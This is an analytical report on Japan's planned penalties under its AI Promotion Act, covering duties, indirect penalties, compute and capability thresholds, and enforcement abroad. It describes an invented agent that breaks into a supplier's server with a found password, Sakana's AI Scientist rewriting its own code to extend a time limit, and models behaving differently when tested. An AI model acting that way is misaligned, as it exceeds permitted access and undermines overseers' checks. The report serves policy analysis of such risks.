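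If the government submitted the amendment at the end of February 2027 and each step took as long as it did in 2025, the Diet would pass it in late May and the new duties would apply from the beginning of September. Officials would have three months between the outline and submission, much longer than in 2025, but they have done less of the preparation. The earlier study group met over about six months and held a four-week public consultation on its draft. The working group held four meetings within a month, one of them by circulating documents, which left too little time for a similar consultation on its outline.

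A September start is therefore closer to the earliest possible date than to the likely one. The 2025 Act mainly required the government to set up a headquarters and write a plan, but companies would need time to prepare for binding duties. The Administrative Procedure Act also generally requires the government to take public comments for at least 30 days before it issues the orders that fill in a law's details. The law on large online platforms, under which the communications ministry issued its recommendations to Google and X, may be a better comparison. The Diet passed it in May 2024, and it took effect in April 2025. At the same pace, an amendment passed in May 2027 would bind companies from the spring of 2028.

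In a separate project, the government plans to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make AI easier to use, as Ziegler (2026) reported on 5 December in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*. This project may compete with the penalties bill for the attention of officials and the Diet. On either timetable, Japan could not punish an AI provider under the amended Act until more than a year after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

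## What would companies have to do, and what happens if they refuse?

The amended Act would require the companies it covers to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's demands for information. It would cover AI service providers, the working group's term for companies that offer an information-processing service using AI, if their systems were powerful enough and had enough users in Japan. People who only use those services would face no new penalties, according to Kyodo's report on the outline of 27 November.

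### Safety measures

The working group worded the main duty broadly, as taking measures against risks from AI, but meant it to cover only the cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and unexpected behaviour that prompted the revision. A provider would not breach the duty if its chatbot gave bad legal advice or its image generator imitated an artist's style.

Kyodo reported two concrete requirements. Providers would have to make their AI refuse questions that could help terrorists, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to stop their AI from overstepping its bounds in unexpected ways, for instance by breaking into another company's servers.

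Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They usually add separate programs that screen the questions and answers, because users keep finding wordings that get round the training. Break-ins need other safeguards, since they can happen even when the user means no harm. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser, may break into someone else's server because that is the quickest way to finish an ordinary job. A provider can reduce the danger by limiting the networks the agent can reach, keeping passwords from it, and having a person approve risky steps.

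Kyodo's account suggests that the government would act if it judged a company's measures to be insufficient. That would be more workable than a duty to prevent all harmful answers, which every provider would immediately breach because no developer can make a model refuse every dangerous request. If one user tricked a model into writing a virus, that would be evidence of a weakness but would not prove a breach. Neither Kyodo nor Jiji Press reported how good the measures would have to be.

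A strict duty to refuse can also leave networks less well defended, because a security engineer checking her own company's network asks many of the same questions as a criminal planning to attack it. Faisal reported that providers of AI with offensive cyber capabilities would have to verify their users as well as refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks. Verification would let a provider help the engineer while still refusing unverified users. But neither news agency mentioned a verification duty, and it is not among the provisions the working group listed on 18 November, so it remains unconfirmed.

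It is also unclear when the safety duty would begin. As of their 11 November paper, officials had not yet worked out how to regulate research, development and the provision of services, according to 日本時事新聞. If the duty began only when a company offered a service, it would not cover tests of unreleased models.

### Reports and demands for information

A provider would have to report serious harm without being asked. The state could also use its power of report collection to demand information, whether or not the provider had reported anything.

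The difference matters most for near misses. The reporting item in the 18 November outline, which 日本時事新聞 reproduced, concerns the *occurrence* of serious harm. A provider that found in testing that its model could disable a power grid, or that stopped its agent halfway through a break-in, might therefore not have to report it. The working group also wanted the government to get information quickly when serious harm was likely but had not occurred, so report collection would presumably cover these cases, though officials can ask only about dangers they have heard of. Jiji Press wrote of "serious incidents" instead of serious harm, and if the bill used that term, providers might have to report some near misses.

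The working group wanted the information mainly to help the government decide how to respond. After an attack, for example, officials might warn other companies or help the victims fix the weakness the attackers used. They would therefore send some demands to companies that had done nothing wrong, such as a provider whose model criminals had used despite good safeguards.

Officials would probably ask for logs of an agent's actions, safety test results and descriptions of safeguards, much of which AI developers guard closely. The working group acknowledged that high-performance models involve many trade secrets and wanted the government to take this into account when applying the law. However, it did not propose letting companies refuse to answer on grounds of secrecy, which the voluntary code on training data allows.

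Neither agency reported a deadline for telling the government about an incident. One possible model is Japan's data protection law, which requires a company to send the privacy regulator a first report within about three to five days after a serious leak and a full one within 30 days, or 60 if the leak may have resulted from an attack. An AI break-in that exposed personal data could fall under both laws, and the working group did not want companies to have to file the same report twice.

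### From recommendation to penalty

According to Kyodo, if the government found a provider's safety measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government would order the company to make the improvements. If the company still refused, it would face a penalty.

This goes further than the plan Kyodo reported on 11 November. The government then wanted to issue orders to companies that refused to talk after something had gone wrong, mainly when a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, ran out of control or was involved in an attack. Under the later outline, officials could issue an order because a company's measures were inadequate, without waiting for an accident.

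A recommendation is administrative guidance, so a company may decline it. A company that thinks the recommendation has no legal basis can also ask officials to withdraw it.

Because an order is binding, the Administrative Procedure Act gives the company more protection. Officials generally have to tell the company what they intend to order and why, and let it reply, unless the matter is too urgent. The company can ask a court to annul the order, but it has to obey in the meantime unless the court grants a stay.

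The 18 November outline would let officials recommend or order safety measures. They could clearly tell a provider to repair a filter or restrict what an agent can do. It is less clear whether they could make a provider withdraw a whole service from Japan, and neither agency reported such a power.

The working group did not specify the type of penalty in that outline. If it is criminal, the government could not impose it alone. Officials would file a complaint, prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges, and a court would give the verdict. The data protection law has the same sequence, and the privacy regulator has taken a case under it as far as a complaint. In 2022 the regulator recommended, and then ordered, that a website operator stop publishing bankrupt people's names and addresses on a map. The operator did not comply, and the regulator filed a criminal complaint in January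 2023, about six months after the recommendation.

### Why the penalty would be indirect

A provider with poor safeguards would commit an offence only if it defied the government. The working group called this an indirect penalty (間接的な罰則). It generally objected to regulating AI development and use in themselves. It also reasoned that the state needed the power to gather information and companies needed a duty to provide it, with penalties to back up both.

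There are also practical arguments for this choice, though 日本時事新聞's account of the outline does not mention them. A criminal offence has to be clear enough for people to know in advance what they must not do, and "inadequate safety measures" is too vague for that. An order specifies what one company must do and by when, so a court can easily check whether the company complied. Direct penalties for poor safeguards could also discourage honest reporting, because a company that reported an accident would be giving prosecutors evidence against itself.

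The drawback is that companies would have less reason to act early. A provider could put off expensive safeguards, wait for a recommendation and then comply without penalty. If an accident happened first, the victims could sue and customers might leave, but the state could not punish the failure that caused it. The European Union and California are stricter because their authorities can seek fines for a breach of the law itself, without first ordering the company to comply.

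The working group's reasoning rules out direct penalties but allows the emergency orders that came up at its first meeting. The government would skip the recommendation and order the company to act at once, but the company would still face a penalty only if it disobeyed. The privacy regulator already has a similar power for urgent cases in which someone is seriously harming people's rights.

An agent can do serious damage in a few hours, so a recommendation with a deadline several weeks away would be of little use during a break-in. Yet the sequence Kyodo reported starts with a recommendation, and neither agency mentioned an exception for emergencies. This looks like a more serious gap than the absence of direct penalties, since even a heavy fine would come too late to stop the attack.

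### Which refusals would be punishable?

The reasoning in the 18 November outline is inconsistent with its list of provisions. The table compares both with the agencies' reports on the later outline.

| What the company does | 18 November: reasoning | 18 November: list of provisions | 27 November: agency reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has inadequate safeguards | No penalty | No penalty | No immediate penalty |
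| Fails to report serious harm on its own initiative | Not mentioned | Penalty | Unclear |
| Ignores a demand for information | Penalty | Penalty, probably | Unclear |
| Ignores a recommendation | Penalty | Not mentioned | An order follows |
| Disobeys an order | Not mentioned | Penalty | Penalty |

A company could most likely decline a recommendation without committing an offence. The passage on reasoning is probably loose shorthand for the whole sequence. If ignoring a recommendation were an offence, the recommendation would in effect be an order, and the separate power to issue orders would have little purpose. The first draft and the agencies' reports also fit this reading.

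It is less clear what would happen to a company that failed to report. Kyodo wrote in general terms that the revision would penalize companies that did not comply with the safety and reporting duties, but it described the steps only for inadequate safety measures. Jiji Press mentioned only orders.

The working group had complained that some companies did not cooperate with inquiries, so it would be odd for the bill to have no penalty for ignoring a demand for information. Without one, officials might have to issue a recommendation and then an order before they learned anything. Even that might not work, because the orders in the 18 November list concern safety measures and may not require companies to answer questions.

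The bill could also treat a company that fails to report an incident differently from one that ignores a direct demand, as the data protection law does. Under that law, a company that ignores the privacy regulator's demand for information commits an offence straight away, whereas one that fails to report a leak can expect a recommendation first and then an order. A demand for logs is hard to misunderstand, but a company can reasonably misjudge whether an incident is serious enough to report. The same approach would therefore be sensible for AI, at least until companies know what counts as serious harm.

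### Inspections, false reports and public naming

Faisal also wrote that officials could inspect a company on site if its safeguards were lacking, that the law would penalize false reports, and that the government could publicly name companies that did not comply with recommendations or orders. So far, Faisal's article is the only source for these provisions. Jiji Press and Kyodo did not mention them, and the working group did not list them on 18 November, though it may have added them by 27 November.

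Inspection powers are plausible, because Japanese regulators often have them. Under the data protection law, the regulator can demand reports and enter a company's premises, and a company that gives false answers commits the same offence as one that gives none. The AI bill would need a similar rule on false answers, or a company could avoid a penalty for withholding information by sending a misleading reply. Inspections would help most with companies that keep their records in Japan.

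The government already names companies publicly, as it did with X over Grok, even though the AI Promotion Act gives it no specific power to do so. Adding that power to the Act would give officials a firmer legal basis and put some pressure on companies at the recommendation stage, when they could otherwise refuse without consequence.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. Halden, an AI provider that the amended Act covers, sells an agent that does routine office work. A Japanese clinic asks the agent to find out why a delivery is late. The agent finds an old password online and uses it to log in to the server of the clinic's supplier, a medical goods distributor in Nagoya. It copies the delivery schedule along with 40,000 customer records, and accidentally changes a setting, which stops the distributor's ordering system for two days. Several hospitals run short of supplies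 and postpone operations.

Halden has probably breached its safety duty, because it did nothing to stop the agent from using a password that the clinic had no right to use, but the government cannot punish Halden for the break-in. The police may not be able to do much either, since Japan's law on unauthorised computer access punishes people who break in deliberately, and nobody told the agent to break in. The distributor can sue for damages.

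Three days later, Halden's engineers find the break-in in their logs, and the company decides not to report it. If the postponed operations count as serious harm, Halden has now also breached its duty to report. Under the provisions listed on 18 November, that could lead directly to a penalty. If the bill follows the data protection law, Halden can expect a recommendation first and then an order. If the government has defined serious harm to cover only deaths, Halden had no duty to report the break-in.

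The distributor, however, has to report the leaked records to the privacy regulator, which alerts the officials in charge of AI. They formally demand the agent's logs within ten days, and Halden does not reply. Under the present Act, officials can only ask again. If penalties are added, Halden would be more likely to face one for this silence than for any of its earlier failures.

Halden's lawyers persuade it to cooperate, and it sends the logs a month late. It may still face a penalty for missing the deadline. Sending altered logs would have been a further offence only if the bill contains the penalty for false reports that Faisal described.

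Officials conclude from the logs that Halden's safeguards were inadequate. They recommend that Halden block the agent from logging in to any system its customer does not control, and give it 30 days to do so. Halden objects that the agent could then no longer order supplies or book flights. It offers instead to have the agent ask the customer for approval before each new login, and does not install the block by the deadline. The government probably cannot punish this refusal, though it might be able to publicise it. Officials may also decide that Halden's alternative is good enough, in which case only the company's earlier silence could still lead to a penalty.

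Suppose officials reject the alternative because a clinic's receptionist is unlikely to know which logins are safe. They notify Halden that they intend to order the block, consider its written reply, and issue the order with a two-week deadline. Before the deadline, the agent breaks into another company's server. Halden has still not committed an offence under the amended Act, because it has not yet disobeyed the order. With an emergency power, officials could have ordered the block on the day they read the logs.

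Halden then sues to annul the order. If the court grants a stay, Halden can leave the agent unchanged until the judgment without risking a penalty. If the court refuses, Halden has to install the block by the deadline and argue its case afterwards. If it misses the deadline, it commits the offence in all three versions of the draft. Assuming the penalty is criminal, prosecutors would have to prove that Halden knowingly disobeyed a valid order, but not that its poor safeguards caused the hospitals' shortages. If Halden installs the block on time and the agent later finds another way into someone's server, the government would probably have to start again with a new recommendation.

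## Which AI systems and companies would be covered?

The Halden example assumed that the amended Act covers the company. For a real provider, that would depend on how capable its AI is and how widely people in Japan use it. The working group has agreed on these two tests in outline but has not published a figure for either.

### One cell out of four

日本時事新聞 described a grid that officials drew up for the 11 November meeting. It divides AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into "specified" risks and all others. Hard law would apply in only one of the four cells.

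| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above the performance line | Hard law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| AI below the performance line | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

Providers would have new duties only for systems above the capability threshold, and only for specified risks. If a leading chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, its provider would have no new duties because defamation is not a specified risk. If a criminal uses a weak model to write a crude computer virus, the risk is specified, but the provider would still have no new duties because the model is below the threshold.

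The exclusion of weak models is harder to defend, because a virus does the same damage whichever model wrote it. The best argument for it is that a weak model adds little to what a criminal could already do with a search engine and ready-made hacking tools, so duties on its provider would prevent few attacks. That holds only if the threshold still covers stronger models as small models improve, since a harmless model may have a dangerous successor of the same size.

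The guidelines for the other three cells are also changing. A separate group of nine experts is revising the risk section of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) ("Working group reviewing AI risks moves to draft classification after three meetings"). The current version lists more than 20 risks, including false answers, leaks of confidential information and energy use. In March 2026 the ministries added unintended actions by AI agents and the generation of malicious code by AI. The next version, due in late March 2027, may include separate guidance for developers, providers and users on how to limit an agent's permissions and stop it when it behaves abnormally.

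The guidelines and the bill would therefore overlap. A company whose agent falls below the bill's threshold would get voluntary advice on much the same danger that a company with a more capable agent would have to control by law. Outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of rules because the officials supporting the guidelines group haven't published their papers from any of its three meetings.

### The specified risks

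The specified risks, which prompted the revision, are misuse of AI for purposes such as cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. 日本時事新聞 reported that, under the 18 November outline, these risks count only if they cause serious disruption to society.

The requirement of serious disruption excludes most everyday failures, such as an agent unexpectedly deleting one customer's files. An agent that stopped payments at a large bank for a day would probably meet it. Cases such as Halden's, in which several hospitals postponed operations, fall between these two, and the group has not said how many people an incident would have to affect.

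The list of misuses may also be open-ended. In the newspaper's account, など ("and the like") follows CBRNE terrorism, so the group may have meant its two examples only as illustrations. Election interference and large-scale fraud could then qualify if they were disruptive enough. A bill that backs these duties with penalties would need a closed list or a much tighter definition.

### Performance and use in Japan

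The performance test would cover only providers of AI capable of playing a central part in causing serious harm. It doesn't mention the AI's size or cost. The group is considering exempting services whose specifications make them low-risk, for example because they are specialised for one purpose. A program that reads chest X-rays or translates restaurant menus would presumably be exempt.

Specialisation alone would be a poor reason to exempt a service, because some highly specialised systems could be dangerous, such as those built only to find software flaws or design proteins. The 2023 US presidential order took account of this. Its reporting threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute for general models, but a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Japan could also set lower thresholds for some specialised models, or it could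 exempt specialised services only if their providers showed that the specialisation made them safer.

The second test, which the group considered reasonable, is how much people in Japan use a service. Because the Act is a domestic law, the group wanted it to cover only services that could cause serious harm in Japan. It also thought providers should be able to tell that they have legal duties. If people in Japan use a foreign provider's service "to a certain extent", the group wanted the law to cover that provider as a matter of course, but how Japan could enforce the law against it is a separate problem.

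Kyodo's report on the final outline described this test as a certain number of users in Japan. Users are hard to count when one company builds on another's model. If a bank in Osaka builds a chatbot on an American model and two million customers use it, the American company could count one user or two million. The European Union's AI Act has a separate measure for business customers. When the European Commission classifies a model, one factor it considers is the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

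The number of users is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Twenty people with a capable hacking model could shut down a port, even from another country. The test makes more sense as a matter of fairness, since it spares a small foreign company with a few dozen Japanese customers from studying Japanese law. But it might also exempt the provider of a very dangerous model with few users. The government could avoid this by lowering the user threshold for more capable models.

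It is also unclear whether companies would have to determine for themselves whether they are covered. Faisal wrote that the government would designate "specified service providers" by their user base and the performance of their products, with Japan AISI assessing performance. Neither Kyodo nor Jiji Press mentioned designation. Japan already uses it under its law on large online platforms, where the communications ministry names the companies that have to comply. The first group, named in 2025, included Google, Meta, TikTok and X. Designation would spare companies the uncertainty that members had worried about at their first meeting, but a new model could be on sale for months before officials had assessed it.

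### Measuring a model by its training compute

The working group has yet to choose a numerical line for performance, but its papers compared two foreign ones, both based on training compute.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

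Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. They perform about four more per parameter to work out how changing it would improve the model's predictions.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be roughly the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Training it would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and this model would use 3.6 times that amount. It would fall below the threshold in California's law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than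 10^26 FLOP, because it would use 36 per cent of that.

A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about a month to perform 10^25 operations and about ten months to perform 10^26.

The two laws also use their thresholds differently. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, but a provider can argue that its model is exceptionally safe, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. California makes its threshold part of the definition of a covered model. It also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so a university or start-up with less revenue avoids those duties even if it trains a very large model.

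The working group wanted Japan's rules to fit with foreign ones to limit the burden on global companies, so copying one of these numbers would be an obvious choice. The choice between them would matter little to the companies the bill is mainly aimed at, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they already have to comply in both places. It would matter more to companies just behind them, including Chinese developers and perhaps, in a few years, Japanese ones.

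Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, so it can know a year ahead that it will need safeguards and a reporting procedure. Officials can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Two engineers working from the same records will get nearly the same answer, which helps if a court has to decide whether the law applied.

### Why members doubted that compute would last

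One view at the first meeting was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would keep falling, and that the law would also have to classify models by measuring their capabilities. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) supports the point about compute. It estimated that the amount needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. If eight months is right and the trend continues, a developer could match the model in the example after about 15 months using less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

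DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown how much compute developers can save. Its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, but they are divided into many small sub-networks, and the model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. The formula counts only those 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the compute in the example. A year later, DeepSeek reported that a variant of V3.2, built from the same base, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Later training adds to the total, but it would have had to triple the original figure to reach the EU's threshold.

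The result makes it hard to assume that a model below 10^25 FLOP is weak, although skill in mathematics is different from the ability to break into a power company. It also creates a problem for the Japanese bill. Faisal named DeepSeek among the companies the bill would cover, but a threshold based on compute alone, set at the EU's level, would have excluded V3. DeepSeek has released newer models since, so the estimate doesn't show whether such a threshold would cover the company today.

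Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, or run many copies and keep the best result. Either can greatly improve performance without changing the training compute figure. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute.

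A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many companies. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, including some whose models are mediocre by then. Officials would have to supervise these providers even though they pose little danger, while the law would not cover a more capable competitor that used less compute.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test would measure the danger more directly. For cyberattacks, evaluators can build an imitation company network, give an AI agent access to one machine, and record how far it gets without human help. For biological weapons, they can ask people without specialist training to plan a difficult laboratory task, some with the model's help and some with only the internet, and have experts compare the plans. The law might then cover models that can take over the whole imitation network, or that raise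 the untrained group's success rate by a set amount.

Such a test would fit far better than a compute threshold with the working group's description of the AI it wants to cover, because it would identify dangerous models even if they were trained with little compute and could clear harmless models that were trained with a lot.

The drawback is that a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. Results also depend on how the evaluators run the test. A model may fail with simple tools and succeed with better ones a month later, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Even a careful developer may not get a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out, though it had not established, that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make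 a CBRN weapon. A company can sensibly act on that kind of doubt, but a statute needs a rule for whether it covers such a model.

Japan could combine the two measures. Providers of models above a fairly low compute threshold, perhaps below the EU's, would have to notify the government and have those models tested. The safety duty would apply only to models that showed dangerous capabilities. Officials would also need the power to test a model below the threshold if they had good reason to suspect it had such capabilities. Providers could then predict which models would need testing, and the tests would accurately identify which ones should be subject to the safety duty. However, Japan AISI would need enough staff and equipment to test every model promptly.

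Indirect penalties make some vagueness about coverage easier to accept, because a company that received an order would know that officials considered it covered. Vagueness would be a bigger problem for the duty to report serious harm, since a company has to decide quickly, and for itself, whether that duty applies.

### Companies that build on another company's model

Most businesses that sell AI services in Japan did not develop the underlying models. Kyodo reported on 11 November that the industry was divided into basic research, foundation model development and services for users, and that the government had not yet decided which of these to regulate.

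Three lawyers who are now among the working group's seven members, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, were considering binding rules for frontier models more than a year before the Diet passed the Act without penalties. In February 2024, they and their colleagues distinguished between developers, providers and users in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft proposal on legal governance for responsible AI"), and raised the question of whether frontier models needed their own law.

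In the 18 November outline, the group thought it reasonable for the provider of the underlying AI to bear the main responsibility for safety measures. If a company only builds in AI whose safety is already ensured by law, the group wanted the government to think carefully before imposing the same duties on that company. A travel agency that uses a leading American model in its booking assistant could then rely on the American company to handle dangerous questions. This is sensible because the agency cannot retrain the model and may not be able to see how its filters work.

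However, the group has not ruled out duties for such companies. Its reasoning assumes that someone upstream is covered and that the company only builds the model into its own product. If a company uses an open-weight model whose developer offers no service in Japan, there may be no provider above it with a duty to make the model safe. Some companies also retrain a model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals, or give it passwords and tools that its developer never tested it with.

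The European Commission uses another compute threshold for retraining. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule is clear, but undoing a model's safety training takes far less compute. A better test for Japan might be whether the company has changed the safeguards or given the system new powers to act.

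Companies that only use AI would have no new duties, but the line between users and providers may become less clear. Shoji Watanabe (2025) pointed out in the lecture slides *AIの現状と課題* ("The state of AI and its challenges") that companies collect data as they use AI and may become developers themselves. A manufacturer that trained an agent for its own factories would be a user. If it sold the same agent to its suppliers, it would become an AI service provider, and whether it had any duties would depend on the performance test.

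### Where Japanese developers would probably fall

Three Japanese developers, NTT, SB Intuitions and Sakana AI, appeared at the hearing on 11 November. NTT and SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of SoftBank, could easily meet a criterion based on use in Japan because their groups have so many customers there. They would probably still not be covered, because their systems would fall short on performance.

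NTT's tsuzumi 2, released in October 2025, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics chip. By the rule of thumb, NTT would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times as many as in the example. NTT is very unlikely to have used close to that many.

SB Intuitions trained its 70-billion-parameter model, Sarashina2-70B, on 2.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The company has also published a larger version with more than 400 billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token. A 400-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would cross the EU's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, only twice as many as Sarashina2-70B was trained on. SB Intuitions is therefore the most likely of the three companies to cross a European-style threshold,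 though it would still be far below California's.

On these figures, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would at first cover only foreign companies. A capability test might also cover Japanese ones as small models improve. Watanabe thought Japan was struggling to compete in building the largest general models but might still produce small ones that perform well. If a Japanese company built a small model that was good at hacking, a compute threshold would not cover it.

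Sakana AI is harder to classify because much of its work is getting better results from other companies' models. One of its own models, TinySwallow, has only 1.5 billion parameters. In 2025, however, Sakana had models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek work together on the same puzzles. They solved more than any of them did alone, a gain that no formula based on Sakana's own training would reflect.

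An earlier Sakana system, the AI Scientist of 2024, used other developers' models to run research experiments by itself. When one experiment took too long, the system tried to rewrite its own code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. This behaviour was unexpected but harmless. If something similar happened on a hospital's network, the Japanese government would have to decide whether to send its recommendation to Sakana, to the developer of the underlying model, or to both.

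## Can Japan enforce the law against OpenAI, Anthropic and other foreign companies?

If Japan chose a performance threshold close to Europe's, nearly every company the amended Act covered would be foreign. The working group thought foreign companies should "naturally" come under the law, according to 日本時事新聞. But the group's outline of 18 November lists five items for the bill, and none is designed to make a company abroad obey. Kyodo had reported a week earlier that if Japan regulated American model developers, it would still have to work out how to protect Japanese users in practice.

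### Japan's dependence on foreign models

In fiscal 2024, 26.7 per cent of people had used generative AI, nearly three times the share a year earlier, according to the communications ministry's 2025 white paper. Just over half of companies used it somewhere in their work. Neither figure separates foreign services from Japanese ones, but the best-known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, are American. Many products with Japanese names also run on American models. SoftBank, for example, has a joint venture with OpenAI that sells AI systems to Japanese companies.

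The government is a customer too. The Digital Agency runs Gennai, an AI platform for civil servants, and about 950 of the agency's 1,200 staff used it in its first three months in 2025. In October 2025 the agency announced a partnership with OpenAI to add the company's models. It has also been trying out Japanese models on the platform.

Japan paid foreigners 6.7 trillion yen more for digital services in 2024 than it earned from them, according to *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing the competitiveness of Japan's AI industry and AI safety"), an October 2025 slide deck by Tsuruoka, an industry ministry official. Most of this "digital deficit" comes from older services such as cloud computing, online advertising and video streaming, but Tsuruoka warned that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen it.

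In its white paper of May 2026, the Liberal Democratic Party treated dependence on foreign suppliers as a security problem. It wanted defence, essential infrastructure, public administration and advanced research to have substitutes and to keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off, but it did not want Japan to make everything itself. The white paper also cited a budget of 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026 to develop a Japanese foundation model for robots and other machines. The party wanted the project to produce an agent system on a par with the world's best models by 2027.

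Until such substitutes exist, dependence gives Japan a strong reason to supervise foreign developers and makes it costly to shut one of them out.

### A law can apply abroad without being enforceable there

The Diet can pass a law that covers a company in San Francisco if the company serves people in Japan, and many countries have laws like this. But Japanese officials can't force a company to comply on American soil without the consent of the United States, so the law applies much more widely than they can enforce it.

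Japan's data protection law went through the same change that the government now plans for AI. Until April 2022, the privacy regulator could only give foreign companies advice or recommendations. An amendment then allowed it to demand reports from them and issue orders, with penalties for refusal. In June 2023 the regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data for training without consent, addressing the American companies that ran ChatGPT directly. The warning was only guidance, so it did not test the new powers.

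**Serving an order.** An order usually takes effect only when the company receives it. Sending a compulsory document into another country can infringe that country's sovereignty, so Japanese authorities often go through a consulate. In 2008 the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, tried to serve a document this way on the mining company BHP Billiton, which it was investigating over a planned takeover. When the company declined to accept the document, the commission posted a public notice. The law treats a document as delivered a set period after such a notice. Public notice solves the legal problem but takes weeks, which is a long time if an AI agent is breaking into servers. The data protection law has its own rules for serving documents abroad, and the AI bill would need such rules too.

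**Inspecting premises.** Even if the bill contains the on-site inspections Faisal described, officials could inspect only offices in Japan. A sales office in Tokyo is unlikely to hold training records or logs of an agent's actions. Officials could demand these records from the parent company, but would have few ways to check whether they were complete.

American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, and California's statute on foreign judgments expressly excludes them. Japan would therefore have to collect from the company's assets in Japan. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so its bank account doesn't belong to the parent, but Japan might be able to collect money that Japanese customers owed directly to the parent.

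Japan could try to prosecute a company's managers, for whom Faisal reported a maximum prison term of one year. The extradition treaty between Japan and the United States covers only offences for which both countries allow more than a year in prison, so Japan could not use it to extradite an American executive who stayed at home. Japan could prosecute a manager who lived in Tokyo, but that person may have had no say in how the model was built. Prosecuting them would be unfair, and it might persuade other companies to keep their staff out of Japan.

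These limits matter less if a company wants to keep doing business in Japan. A Japanese bank would find it hard to justify buying AI from a provider that openly defied an order about cyberattacks, and losing such customers could cost the provider more than any fine. In practice, enforcement therefore depends on what Japan can do to make defiance expensive.

### What Japan could use

| Means | Status in the drafts |
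|---|---|
| Local subsidiary | Not in the list of 18 November; some foreign companies already have one |
| Compulsory domestic representative | Not in the list |
| Public naming | Not in the list; reported only by Faisal |
| Government procurement | Not in the list; possible without the bill |
| Restricting the service | Not in the list |

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Japanese subsidiaries, which represented them at the working group's hearing, according to 日本時事新聞. This gives officials a local contact, which is very useful in an emergency. But a subsidiary may not have the authority to accept an order on its parent's behalf, and the parent can close the subsidiary.

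A compulsory representative would be more dependable. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has such a rule, which the lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* ("What is the role of a domestic representative?"), explains in detail. The Korean law applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. An AI company with no address in the country has to appoint a representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

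- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine under a particular clause of the Act

The representative of a company that develops the most advanced AI submits the results of the company's safety measures to the government. For AI that the law classes as high-impact, the representative helps with safety measures and checks that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the company as having broken it. A company that doesn't appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, whether it is a first or a third offence.

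That fine is trivial for a company with sales of a trillion won, and it is hard to collect from a company with no presence in South Korea, which is the same problem the representative is meant to solve. The rule works mainly on companies that are willing to follow the law but would otherwise have nobody in the country for regulators to deal with. That probably describes most of the companies Japan has in mind. It is surprising that the outline has no such requirement, since the working group wants Japan's rules to match those abroad and the European Union also requires representatives for general-purpose models from outside the bloc.

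The Japanese government can publicly name a company without the company's cooperation or a foreign court's help. Naming works best on companies that sell to cautious corporate customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and worst on companies whose services people use anonymously and for free.

The government could also refuse to buy from a company that defied an order. The strategy panel and study group listed proper government procurement of AI among their policy aims in February 2025, and the Digital Agency has since issued guidelines on buying generative AI. It would be fairly easy to make compliance with the AI Promotion Act a condition of purchase. However, ministries would then lose access to the company's models, so the threat is credible only if they have an alternative that is nearly as good.

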